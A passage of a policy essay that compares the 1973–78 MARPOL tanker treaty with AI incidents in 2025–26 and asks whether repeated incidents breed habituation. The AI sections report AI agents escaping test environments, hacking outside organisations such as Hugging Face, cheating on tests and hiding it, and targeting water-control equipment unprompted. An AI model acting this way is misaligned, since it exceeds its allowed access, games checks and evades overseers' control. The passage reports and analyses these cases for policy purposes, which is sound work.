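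A single shock had produced new law in less than three years, but these conventions dealt mainly with the aftermath of accidents. Most of the oil that tankers put into the sea came from routine ballasting and tank cleaning. An empty tanker needs water as ballast, and crews used to pump it into the cargo tanks, where it mixed with leftover oil, then discharge the mixture before the next port. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts the leftover oil at about 0.4 per cent of the cargo, or 400 tons for an average tanker. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Activities Relating to Title II, Ports and Waterways Safety Act of 1972* (1978), tankers released about 1.35 million tons of oil a year worldwide, 80 per cent of it from ballasting and tank cleaning and 15 per cent from accidents.

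### What the 1973 convention required

The 1973 convention, known as MARPOL (for "marine pollution"), covered oil, chemicals, packaged goods, sewage and garbage, each in its own annex. It set three limits on oil from tankers. Within 50 miles of land, they could discharge only water that left no visible trace of oil. Farther out, they could release no more than 60 litres of oil per mile, and no more than one part in 15,000 of their cargo capacity over a whole voyage. For Mitchell's average tanker, the last limit meant discharging less than 7 tons of oil per voyage instead of 400.

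The convention also required new tankers above 70,000 deadweight tons (the weight a ship can carry) to have segregated ballast tanks, which hold only water. The United States also wanted double bottoms, a second layer of hull beneath the cargo, but the conference voted the idea down. Sidney Wallace, a Coast Guard admiral, later recalled that the British wanted proof of harm before accepting higher standards, while the Americans treated pollution as "guilty until proven innocent" (talk printed in Vernberg, Altekruse and Butler, 1979, *Proceedings of Conference on Oil Tanker Transportation*).

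Fifteen countries signed the convention in 1974, including the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. But the treaty records in ECOLEX's *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* (1973) show that only Jordan, Kenya and Tunisia had joined by the end of 1976. To take effect, the convention needed fifteen countries with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, and these three had almost none.

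The IAEA article attributes the slow ratification to "certain technical problems". The worst concerned Annex II, on liquid chemicals carried in bulk, which governments had to accept along with the oil rules. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, an IMCO committee was still working out in 1977 which chemicals were harmful, how ships should discharge them, and what equipment ports would need to receive the waste. Governments might have ratified slowly even if the public had never stopped thinking about the *Torrey Canyon*.

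Large spills in Europe did not speed them up. The *Jakob Maersk* lost about 88,000 tonnes of oil off Portugal in January 1975, and the *Urquiola* lost about 100,000 tonnes off Spain in May 1976. Each spill was more than three times the size of the one that alarmed Americans in December 1976.

### The winter of 1976–77

At about six in the morning on 15 December 1976, the Liberian tanker *Argo Merchant* ran aground 29 nautical miles southeast of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. The master asked to dump some of the cargo to refloat the ship, but officials refused, according to *Argo Merchant* by NOAA, the American agency for oceans and weather. Attempts to pump the oil out failed. The ship broke up and spilled its entire cargo, about 27,000 tons of heavy fuel oil.

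The *Argo Merchant* was 23 years old when it wrecked. It was 24 nautical miles off course, with a broken gyroscope, outdated charts and a faulty radio direction finder, according to the University of Virginia School of Law's *Oil Tanker MV Argo Merchant Wrecks*. It had already had 14 accidents and breakdowns, yet one of the private societies that certify ships for insurers had given it the top rating the year before.

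More accidents followed over the next ten weeks. The figures below come from NOAA's *1976* (2016). About 300 gallons of oil weigh a ton.

| Date | Vessel | What happened | Oil spilled (US gallons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December | *Argo Merchant* | Ran aground off Nantucket | 7.6 million |
| 17 December | *Sansinena* | Exploded in Los Angeles harbour; 9 killed, 46 injured | 1.3 million |
| 24 December | *Oswego Peace* | Spilled fuel in New London harbour, Connecticut | 5,000 |
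| 27 December | *Olympic Games* | Ran aground in the Delaware River | 145,000 |
| 4 January | *Universe Leader* | Ran aground in the Delaware River with 21 million gallons aboard | none |
| 4 January | *Grand Zenith* | Lost with all hands off New England | 8 million aboard |
| 10 January | *Chester A. Poling* | Broke in half off Massachusetts; 1 killed | 14,000 |
| 17 January | *Irene's Challenger* | Broke apart near Midway Island; 3 killed | 9.6 million aboard |
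| 2 February | *Ethel H* (barge) | Spilled crude oil in New York harbour | 480,000 |
| 26 February | *Hawaiian Patriot* | Broke apart and sank off Hawaii | 31 million |

Most of these accidents were moderate or small compared with the *Torrey Canyon*. The exception was the *Hawaiian Patriot*, which spilled four times as much oil as the *Argo Merchant*. NOAA calls it the largest tanker spill in American waters, but also "little known". It happened far out in the Pacific, after Congress had already held its hearings.

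The *Argo Merchant* did less visible harm than people had feared. Wind and currents carried the oil away from the beaches, and the U.S. Coast Guard thought the Georges Bank fishing grounds had escaped serious damage. A Boston participant in the conference whose proceedings Vernberg and colleagues edited called such conclusions premature, because 93 per cent of the pollock eggs sampled at one site near the wreck had oil on them. For New England's beaches, at least, the spill was a near miss with obvious signs of danger. In Dillon and Tinsley's work, near misses of that kind made people more careful.

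A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on 22 December, recorded in *Oil Spill off Nantucket, Massachusetts* (U.S. Senate, 1976). The following week, officials, a shipping lobbyist and an environmental lawyer appeared on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Oil Spill in the Delaware*. Peter Johnson, of Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, said that the *Argo Merchant* "isn't an isolated case" and that tankers spilled the equivalent of ten such cargoes a year. The Coast Guard's estimates imply a slightly lower figure of seven or eight. The lobbyist, James Reynolds, replied that ships brought in most of the country's 7.3 million barrels of oil a day without trouble.

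### From Carter's message to the London conference

Jimmy Carter, who had campaigned as an environmentalist, became president on 20 January 1977 and soon set up a task force on tankers. On 17 March, in his *Oil Pollution of the Oceans Message to the Congress* (Carter, 1977), he cited the "recent series" of accidents and asked the Senate to approve the 1973 convention. He also called for an international conference by the end of the year.

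In the same message, Carter announced American rules for every tanker over 20,000 deadweight tons that called at an American port, whatever its flag. New tankers would need double bottoms. All tankers, old and new, would need segregated ballast, a second radar, better emergency steering and an inert gas system, which fills the space above the oil with gas too low in oxygen to explode. The rules would take full effect within five years, though he would accept other methods that protected the sea equally well.

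The Coast Guard published draft rules on 16 May. That month the transport secretary, Brock Adams, presented the proposals in London to IMCO's council, which agreed to hold a conference in February 1978. A working group met three times by the end of July, while American officials explained the plan in nine foreign cities, from Oslo to Abidjan. They told governments that disliked it to offer a concrete alternative. A larger IMCO meeting in October left most points open but produced an agenda for the conference.

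The conference met from 6 to 17 February 1978 and adopted a protocol to the convention. The protocol lowered the size above which new crude oil tankers would need segregated ballast from 70,000 deadweight tons to 20,000. This mattered to the United States because about 80 per cent of the tankers that used its ports were below the old threshold. Large new tankers would also need crude oil washing, in which jets of cargo oil clean the tanks during unloading, so that the residue leaves the ship with the cargo. Owners of existing tankers could choose washing instead of segregated ballast. Barker and Allsop point out in *Crude Oil Washing* that this let the ships carry as much oil as before. The Americans did not get a requirement for double bottoms, but builders had to place some ballast tanks where they would shield the cargo in a collision or grounding.

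The protocol also dealt with the problem that had held up ratification. As i-law explains, the protocol put the 1973 convention into effect but postponed its annex on chemicals. This let governments join before experts had finished their work on the annex. The negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement also postponed their hardest annex, but they delayed the rest of the treaty along with it.

A British minister told Parliament that countries could apply the new rules "within a relatively short timescale", according to Hansard (1978). The combined treaty, MARPOL 73/78, came into force on 2 October 1983, more than five years later.

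The tanker *Amoco Cadiz* struck rocks off Brittany on 16 March 1978, a month after the conference ended, so its spill could not have prompted the treaty. Baird Maritime's *Oil on troubled waters* describes how the ship lost its steering in a storm while carrying 223,000 tonnes of crude oil, about eight times the *Argo Merchant*'s cargo. The spill may have encouraged some governments to ratify the treaty, although they took years to do so. ECOLEX dates Britain's ratification to May 1980, West Germany's to January 1982 and Italy's to October 1982.

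### Why these accidents added up

The ten incidents in the table took place within 74 days, so the public had little time to forget one before hearing of the next. A careful observer might have given the cluster less weight, because several ships broke up in heavy winter seas and one bad winter could account for many of the losses. Johnson's worldwide figures were better evidence of a lasting problem, but the cluster probably persuaded voters and senators more, as Kingdon found with air crashes.

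The accidents also seemed to have a common underlying cause, although their immediate causes ranged from an explosion in port to a navigator's mistake. Reporters described old, badly run ships that flew the Liberian flag to avoid taxes and union wages, and several of the tankers in the table fitted the description. Because of this shared explanation, each accident counted as further evidence against the same industry, whereas people who blame each flood on bad luck have no such reason to connect the floods.

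The remedy did not match the causes of tanker accidents very well. Admiral William Benkert of the Coast Guard said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that poor navigation had wrecked the *Argo Merchant* and that a better ship would probably have broken up on the same shoal. The U.S. Coast Guard linked crews to 80 to 85 per cent of tanker accidents. Separate conferences took up crew training, while the revived treaty dealt mainly with oil that tankers released on ordinary voyages. As often happens in a policy window, advocates attached a measure they already had to the problem people were worried about.

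They could do so quickly because most of the measure already existed. Negotiators had a complete text from 1973, four years of experience with its flaws, and a permanent organisation with technical committees and staff. If the same accidents had happened in the winter of 1966, they would have had no such draft. According to the IAEA article, the conference finished its work "barely ten months" after it was first requested.

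But a ready text and a standing forum had also existed when the *Urquiola* spilled its oil off Spain. The accidents in American waters brought in a government that could threaten to act alone. By Reynolds's figures, the United States imported roughly a fifth of all the oil that moved by sea, so few large tanker companies could afford to avoid its ports. The threat was also believable because a 1972 law already allowed the Coast Guard to set standards for foreign ships in American waters. The Coast Guard had extended the 1973 convention's oil rules to foreign tankers on 13 December 1976, two days before the *Argo Merchant* ran aground.

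This changed what shipping countries stood to lose by refusing. Blocking stricter rules in 1973 would have let their shipowners keep the cheaper ones, but in 1978 shipowners might have had to fit double bottoms to use American ports, and might have faced different rules elsewhere. Mitchell writes that most shipping countries objected to the equipment requirements and accepted them largely to avert the American proposal. An earlier paper, *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell 1993), describes how leadership on these rules passed over time from Britain to the United States, which cared more about the problem and had more power to influence other countries.

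Carter might have pushed for tanker rules without the accidents, and the United States had wanted double bottoms since 1973. The tanker market may also have helped. Owners had far more ships than they could use, and requiring segregated ballast would have put some idle ships to work because each tanker would carry less oil. It is also unclear how much repetition added, because the Senate held its first hearing after only two of the ten incidents. But the January hearings and Carter's message both responded to a series of accidents, and the pace of the 1977 negotiations is hard to explain without that series. This is good evidence that the accidents' political effect accumulated, although it might have been small if the same ships had sunk off a country with less power over the oil trade.

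### How much the equipment rules achieved

Tanker spills became much rarer. The International Tanker Owners Pollution Federation, an industry body, has recorded them since 1970. Spills of more than 700 tonnes averaged about 25 a year in the 1970s, 9 in the 1980s, 8 in the 1990s, 3 in the 2000s and 2 in the 2010s.

Routine discharges fell too. The Coast Guard's figures imply that ballasting and tank cleaning released about 1.1 million tons of oil a year in the 1970s. An estimate for IMO put all operational discharges from tankers at about 159,000 tonnes in 1989. In 1990 the US National Research Council credited the MARPOL treaty with "a substantial positive impact" on the amount of oil entering the sea, as quoted in Riviera's *Marpol 73/78 has a proven record of achievement*. Higher oil prices also gave owners a reason to waste less cargo.

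Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* helps separate the effect of the treaty from the effect of prices by comparing the limits on discharges with the rules on equipment. Both sets of rules applied to the same countries over the same period, and owners had strong economic reasons to break both, but compliance with the equipment rules was much higher. Segregated ballast is the clearest example. It added about $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, and brought the owner no economic benefit, so owners would hardly have bought the tanks to save money. Careful handling of the leftover oil, by contrast, could save $17,000 a voyage.

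The equipment rules were also much easier to enforce. To catch an illegal discharge far from land, somebody had to see it, measure it and persuade the ship's flag state to prosecute. An inspector in any port could check whether a tanker had the required tanks, and the port could detain it if it did not. A tanker that kept its ballast water separate from its oil had no oily ballast to dump. Mitchell (1994) concludes that the rules worked by preventing most violations instead of punishing them.

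This is strong evidence that the equipment rules reduced routine pollution, but much weaker evidence about their effect on accidents. Segregated ballast does not prevent groundings, though well-placed tanks can reduce the amount of oil lost. Inert gas systems, better radar, crew training, port inspections and organised shipping lanes probably all contributed to the fall in large spills, and tankers carried less oil in the early 1980s than in the late 1970s. Double hulls, which protect a ship's sides as well as its bottom, came later. Congress required them in 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and IMO adopted its own rule in 1992.

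## AI incidents and the response to them, November 2025 to December 2026

Governments had watched large tanker spills for more than a decade before the London conference in 1978, while the comparable record for AI covers about thirteen months. The incidents are mostly break-ins to computer systems by AI agents, AI models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. American officials did very little after the first four incidents. After the fifth, in July 2026, they wrote letters, opened an investigation and held a Senate hearing, even though habituation should have made each response weaker than the last.

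### Four incidents with little official response

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group, which it called GTG-1002, had used the company's model Claude in several successful espionage operations. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The story made front pages, but a month later there was little urgency in Washington, according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 essay that reviews the incidents up to then. Congress held one hearing on the campaign, which also covered quantum and cloud computing.

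Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and elections authorities. AI did about three quarters of the work. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, including those of taxpayers and domestic violence victims, and gained control of the infrastructure behind Jalisco's state computer systems.

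In May the security company Dragos reported that Claude had also helped attackers break into a large Mexican water utility. The attackers had not planned to interfere with the equipment that runs the water supply, but Claude identified it as a valuable target without being asked. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos later told senators that the attempt to reach that equipment failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Nobody lost water, so the public had little to notice.

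The essay calls the Mexican breach the biggest warning up to that point and says the press badly under-reported it. Security companies, not Anthropic, supplied the details. However, the essay judges the response from the standpoint of Washington, where a theft of Mexican records would have seemed distant even if it had been the first of its kind.

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and posted on public web pages, although nobody had told it to post anything. The disclosure was in a 244-page document about the model, and few people outside the field noticed it.

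The fourth case, JadePuffer, became public on 1 July. According to the security company Sysdig, it appears to be the first documented ransomware attack carried out entirely by AI. People ran the earlier attacks on Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare. Only a few specialist outlets covered JadePuffer.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it earlier that week. On 21 July OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as an unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's newest public model. The models had escaped from a closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability.

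Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later described the scale of the incident to senators (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents had also cheated on the tests and spent days trying to hide it. Painter called the break-in "just an offshoot" of that larger effort.

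Within days, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and John Schulman, a co-founder, called on the company to publish more. OpenAI described the incident as unprecedented and promised a technical report, which it published by early September. Also in July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

Anthropic then searched its own records and found three cases in which its models had left their test environments and hacked outside organisations. These cases seem to have been less serious than those at OpenAI, whose models had shown more advanced hacking skills. Meta disclosed another case on 6 August.

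On 3 August the leaders of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for a briefing. The same day, fifteen Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve all its data on the incident. They cited reports of warning signs inside OpenAI before July.

### Why the July incident drew a response

The Hugging Face break-in was probably less harmful than the Mexican breach, which exposed the records of a large part of Mexico's population. The table compares other features of the incidents that might explain the response.

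| Incident | Did a person direct the attack? | Outside victim? | Did the AI company draw attention to it? | Response in Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, reported November 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part of one hearing |
| Mexican agencies, December 2025 to February 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Little |
| Claude Mythos, disclosed April 2026 | No | None reported | No | Little |
| JadePuffer, reported July 2026 | Apparently not | Yes | No | Little |
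| Hugging Face, July 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Letters, an investigation and a hearing |
| Anthropic's three cases, disclosed after Hugging Face | No | Yes | Yes | Officials concentrated on OpenAI |

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that novelty cannot explain the reaction to the July incident, because earlier incidents had already shown that models could leave confinement, hack without direction and do serious damage. Each feature had appeared before, but July was the first time in this series that a company's own models left a test and attacked an outsider with nobody directing them. As with the Southern Airways hijacking of 1972, people might have reacted strongly to this new kind of incident whether or not they had grown used to the earlier ones.

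The essay also suggests that the July incident made a good story because it sounded like science fiction. This probably helped, but the explanation is hard to test because we tend to decide which stories were good after seeing which ones spread. In the Mythos case, a machine also escaped its makers' control and announced itself online, but hardly anyone outside the field discussed it.

The essay's main explanation for the uneven response is who publicized each incident. AI companies themselves stressed the importance of the July and August incidents, whereas other firms reported the Mexican breach and JadePuffer, and Anthropic mentioned the Mythos case deep in a long document. This explanation fits three of the four neglected incidents but not GTG-1002, which Anthropic announced prominently and newspapers put on their front pages. A company's announcement may be enough to get an incident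 into the news but not to make officials act. OpenAI also had little choice about disclosing the attack, because Hugging Face had reported it five days earlier.

Officials may have responded to the July incident partly because they had someone to hold responsible. Anthropic had presented GTG-1002 as a crime by foreign spies, whom Congress could not summon. In July the attacker was the product of an American company with a famous chief executive, and state attorneys general could order that company to keep its records. Carter had similar leverage over tankers in 1977 because they needed American ports.

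OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also made their disclosures within three weeks of Hugging Face's announcement. Kingdon thought such a cluster can look like a trend, which can draw a stronger reaction. One strong response is too little evidence to tell these explanations apart, and several could be right.

### Jacob Coxon's warning

Congress did hardly anything more for the next five weeks. On Tuesday 8 September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". On Thursday Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that both senators cited the Hugging Face incident but also appeared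 to be responding to concerns Coxon had raised.

The August letters were therefore a response to the incidents, while the investigation and the later hearing were partly a response to Coxon's resignation. Hawley acted 51 days after OpenAI confirmed its models' role, but only two days after Coxon resigned. An insider's warning can evidently revive interest in an incident even when there has been no new harm.

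Coxon was also far from the first insider to give such a warning. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares how widely several of these warnings were viewed. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million in 48 hours. Coxon's passed 100 million within days, and Axios' *The AI twilight zone* put the number at 142 million.

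Seven months after Sharma's warning, the audience was more than a hundred times as large, although comparing only Leike with Sharma might have suggested that the public was tired of such warnings. View counts are a rough measure because they depend on how a platform promotes posts, and these figures cover different periods, but those factors alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

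Coxon's authority does not explain it. Axios describes Coxon as a low-level employee who had been at Anthropic for four months, while Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, later won a Nobel Prize. Coxon did get support from inside the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI would kill humanity within a decade at over 10 per cent.

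Lichtenberg offers another possibility, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named an "availability cascade". People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and a small accident can start it, such as which accounts share a post first. If this happened, Coxon's reach is weak evidence about how strong the argument was or what effect earlier warnings had.

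Politicians from both parties reacted within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had argued strongly for beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator set safety rules. Such proposals were a long way from becoming law. ABC News notes that even narrow attempts to regulate technology companies had repeatedly failed in Congress.

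### The slowdowns and the Senate hearing

AI companies changed course before Congress did. Later in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in AI development, and Altman also scaled back development at OpenAI. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Amodei warned at the same time that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. The slowdowns were voluntary, so the companies could end them at any time. The companies' own employees had already asked for help with pacing in July.

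Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September. Altman declined to attend. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, told senators, "These are our warning shots." Hawley asked why AI developers should not have to pay for the damage their systems cause, and the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to consider making them liable, without proof of fault, for deaths, injuries and damage to critical infrastructure.

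Senators took the incidents seriously but disagreed about what to do. Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, worried that China would not slow down if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted this because a government that tightly controls the internet seemed unlikely to let AI agents operate unchecked. Concern about China would have been an obstacle to strict rules even after the first incident, so a failure to legislate would not show that senators had lost interest.

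The day before the hearing, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the incident. It asked the court to bar the company's agents from accessing other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious.

### The Security Council and the Washington summit

On 23 September the United Nations Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which held the presidency, called the meeting, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed ambassadors. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the United States and China as taking opposite positions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said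 that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance."

That day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The intrusion happened in June, during another internal exercise. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw individual patients' records.

President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. American and Chinese officials had discussed AI during trade talks a few days earlier, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the end of the visit, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls the dialogue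 the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text and in November in the Chinese text.

Neither text created a treaty, and the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Like the nuclear accident convention of 1986, the channel provides for little beyond warnings between governments, but it has even less detail than that convention or the International Health Regulations. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements left out who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify and what should happen after an alert.

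It is also unclear how useful the channel would have been for the incidents so far. Hugging Face and OpenAI are both American companies, so the United States had no obvious reason to warn China about the July break-in. China would have been very unlikely to use the channel to report a campaign by its own spies.

The summer's incidents probably made the agreement easier to reach by putting AI on every leader's agenda. But the two governments had other reasons to agree. They had held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, before any of these incidents, and in 2026 they wanted to steady their relations after a trade war. The agreement may have been possible because neither government had to give up much. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

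### What happened in November

The promised exchange seems to have taken place only as part of a meeting between the two presidents. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later neither government had announced a separate date for the talks.

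Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. He described this as a major achievement of the trip. The agreement went further than a November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

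China's account was more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination on AI's security risks and says AI must always remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes the result as "minimum guardrails", but the only guardrail Bessent spelled out was the military understanding. Neither Bessent nor Xinhua described an exchange of testing methods or rules for the incident channel.

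The meeting therefore produced a political statement about weapons, although the summer's incidents had involved commercial models that escaped from tests. Rivalry explains this better than a loss of interest does. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. At the summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Both presidents still gave AI a prominent place in their talks four months after the Hugging Face incident, and they planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

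### Counting AI incidents

To test for habituation, we would want to divide the response by the number of incidents, which two public databases try to count. One of them, the AI Incident Database, collects reports of harm from AI systems and numbers each incident. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 109 incidents that the database added from February to April 2026, which brought its numbering to 1,470.

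The largest group, with 22 incidents, was scams and consumer fraud that used faked video or audio, such as false endorsements by well-known doctors. Another 16 involved political misinformation. Only seven were failures by agents and similar software, such as the deletion of a company's production database, and five were cyberattacks or other malicious uses, including the Mexican breach. The kinds of incident that led to the Senate hearing thus made up about 11 per cent of the new entries.

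The second database is the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. In late May 2026 it listed about 15,355 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the first. It uses software to find them in news reports, and it includes hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm.

One of the monitor's entries covers 5.7 billion attempted cyberattacks in Argentina over a year. Another covers the Spanish football league's plan to have AI evaluate referees, which the software classed as a hazard. The software also classed a Brazilian system as an incident, although the system had reduced motorcycle accidents. A total that gives each entry the same weight doesn't measure how much harm AI is doing.

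The OECD remarks that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The share could have fallen only because other AI news, such as news about products or investment, grew faster. For example, if AI news grew from 1,000 events a month to 3,000, and incidents from 100 to 200, the number of incidents would double while their share fell from 10 per cent to under 7. The reported fall also predates the Hugging Face incident, so it doesn't show how attention has changed since.

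Both databases have a reporting bias because they can record only what somebody discovered and made public. Atherton says the archive captures a fraction of an unreported or under-reported reality. Some incidents added from February to April dated from as early as 2022, partly because Atherton had been searching news sources in the Balkans and south-eastern Europe for cases that others had missed. On a graph of new entries, those searches would look like a rise in incidents.

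Companies can produce the same effect. Anthropic found its three cases because the OpenAI incident led it to look, and Australians learned in September of an intrusion that had happened in June. Suppose AI systems cause 20 incidents every month and the public normally hears of two. If a shock leads companies to search their records and disclose eight, the public count quadruples although the danger has not changed. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, worried that many incidents might never become public.

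Reporting bias can also hide habituation. Suppose editors grow bored and cover one of those 20 incidents instead of two, at the same length as before. A database built from news reports would then record half as many incidents, with the same coverage per recorded incident, so habituation would look like an improvement in safety. To avoid this, researchers need a count that does not depend on the news, such as mandatory reports to a regulator.

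### Polls and attention

The polls Lichtenberg cites show rising hostility to the AI industry, but mostly over data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from around the start of September, 64 per cent of respondents said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about higher electricity prices. Gallup and Economist/YouGov polls both found at least 71 per cent opposed having a data centre nearby.

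Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup all found that opinion shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. The Hugging Face incident came months later, so it cannot have caused the shift. But the shift may have made politicians more willing to confront AI companies. It may also help explain why Coxon's warning reached so many more people than Sharma's, which came just as opinion was turning.

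It does not explain everything, because officials largely ignored the Mythos and JadePuffer cases, which also came after the turn. The polls also do not show whether people had become more or less worried about AI systems escaping control, since someone can oppose a data centre because of an electricity bill without having heard of Hugging Face.

Governments' attention is easier to track. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, but leaders mentioned it for many reasons, including unequal access to it. The November meeting in Shenzhen is weak evidence that interest lasted, because the two governments had already scheduled an AI exchange for that month.

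Neither the view counts nor the speeches show how attention changed between September and December. Researchers would need the same measure every month to see that, such as searches for AI incidents or the share of people who name AI as one of the country's biggest problems. Even a clear fall since September would not by itself show habituation, since Downs would expect attention to fall after any such peak.

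### What thirteen months can show about habituation

The record rules out the simplest version of habituation, in which the first incident draws the strongest response and each later one draws less. Officials did much more after the Hugging Face incident than after GTG-1002. Accumulation fits the order of events better, since several ignored incidents came before one that produced action. But pressure could have built only if officials noticed the earlier incidents, and few people seem to have heard of JadePuffer or the Mythos case. The earlier incidents may have mattered mainly to the specialists who were ready to testify by September.

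Even the order is weak evidence. If repetition made no difference and the incidents were otherwise alike, the strongest response would still fall in the last three of the table's six rows half the time.

The incidents were also very different from one another. Models became more capable over the thirteen months, and the people directing them did less of the work. A stronger reaction in July could therefore have been a reasonable response to greater danger rather than an effect of repetition.

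The closest thing to a test of habituation is the contrast between OpenAI's case and the similar ones that Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards. The politics had hardly changed, yet officials concentrated on OpenAI, as habituation would predict. However, Anthropic's cases were less serious, and Anthropic had found and reported them itself. Officials may also have seen no need for separate inquiries, since Hawley asked about "other incidents of AI models going rogue" in his investigation of OpenAI.

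Judging by the other cases, a better test might take a long time. Gallagher's study of flood insurance, for example, drew on 28 years of records. For AI, we would learn more from a second incident as serious as the one at Hugging Face, with another American company responsible and a similar Congress in office, than from the next hundred entries in either database.

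## Would a steady stream of moderate AI incidents weaken pressure for agreement?

Nobody knows when a second incident like the one at Hugging Face will come. Until it does, anyone who expects AI incidents to lose their political force has to argue from other disasters and from the way AI is developing. The argument has four premises:

1. AI incidents will be frequent, and most will do moderate harm.
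2. Each will draw a weaker response than the one before.
3. International agreement depends on peaks of attention rather than on the general level of concern.
4. Nothing else will sustain the pressure for an agreement.

If all four premises are true, a steady stream of moderate incidents would use up public alarm without producing the peak that a treaty needs. But the argument depends on all four, and someone who gave each a 75 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, should give all four together only a 32 per cent chance.

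Whether a steady stream of moderate incidents weakens pressure also depends on what we compare it with. Ten moderate incidents might create less pressure than one shocking incident but more than none, because each can add some pressure even as the response shrinks. The stream would lead to less pressure than no incidents only if it also weakened the reaction to a serious incident later.

### Will incidents be frequent and mostly moderate?

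This premise has the best support. *When AI Escapes*, a newsletter article, lists cases at Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) that are similar to the Hugging Face incident. *Scientific American* describes the disclosed damage at Hugging Face as limited. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) reports that the agents reached the internet but did not copy out their own weights, the numbers that make up a model. They kept running on OpenAI's computers, so the company could still shut them down.

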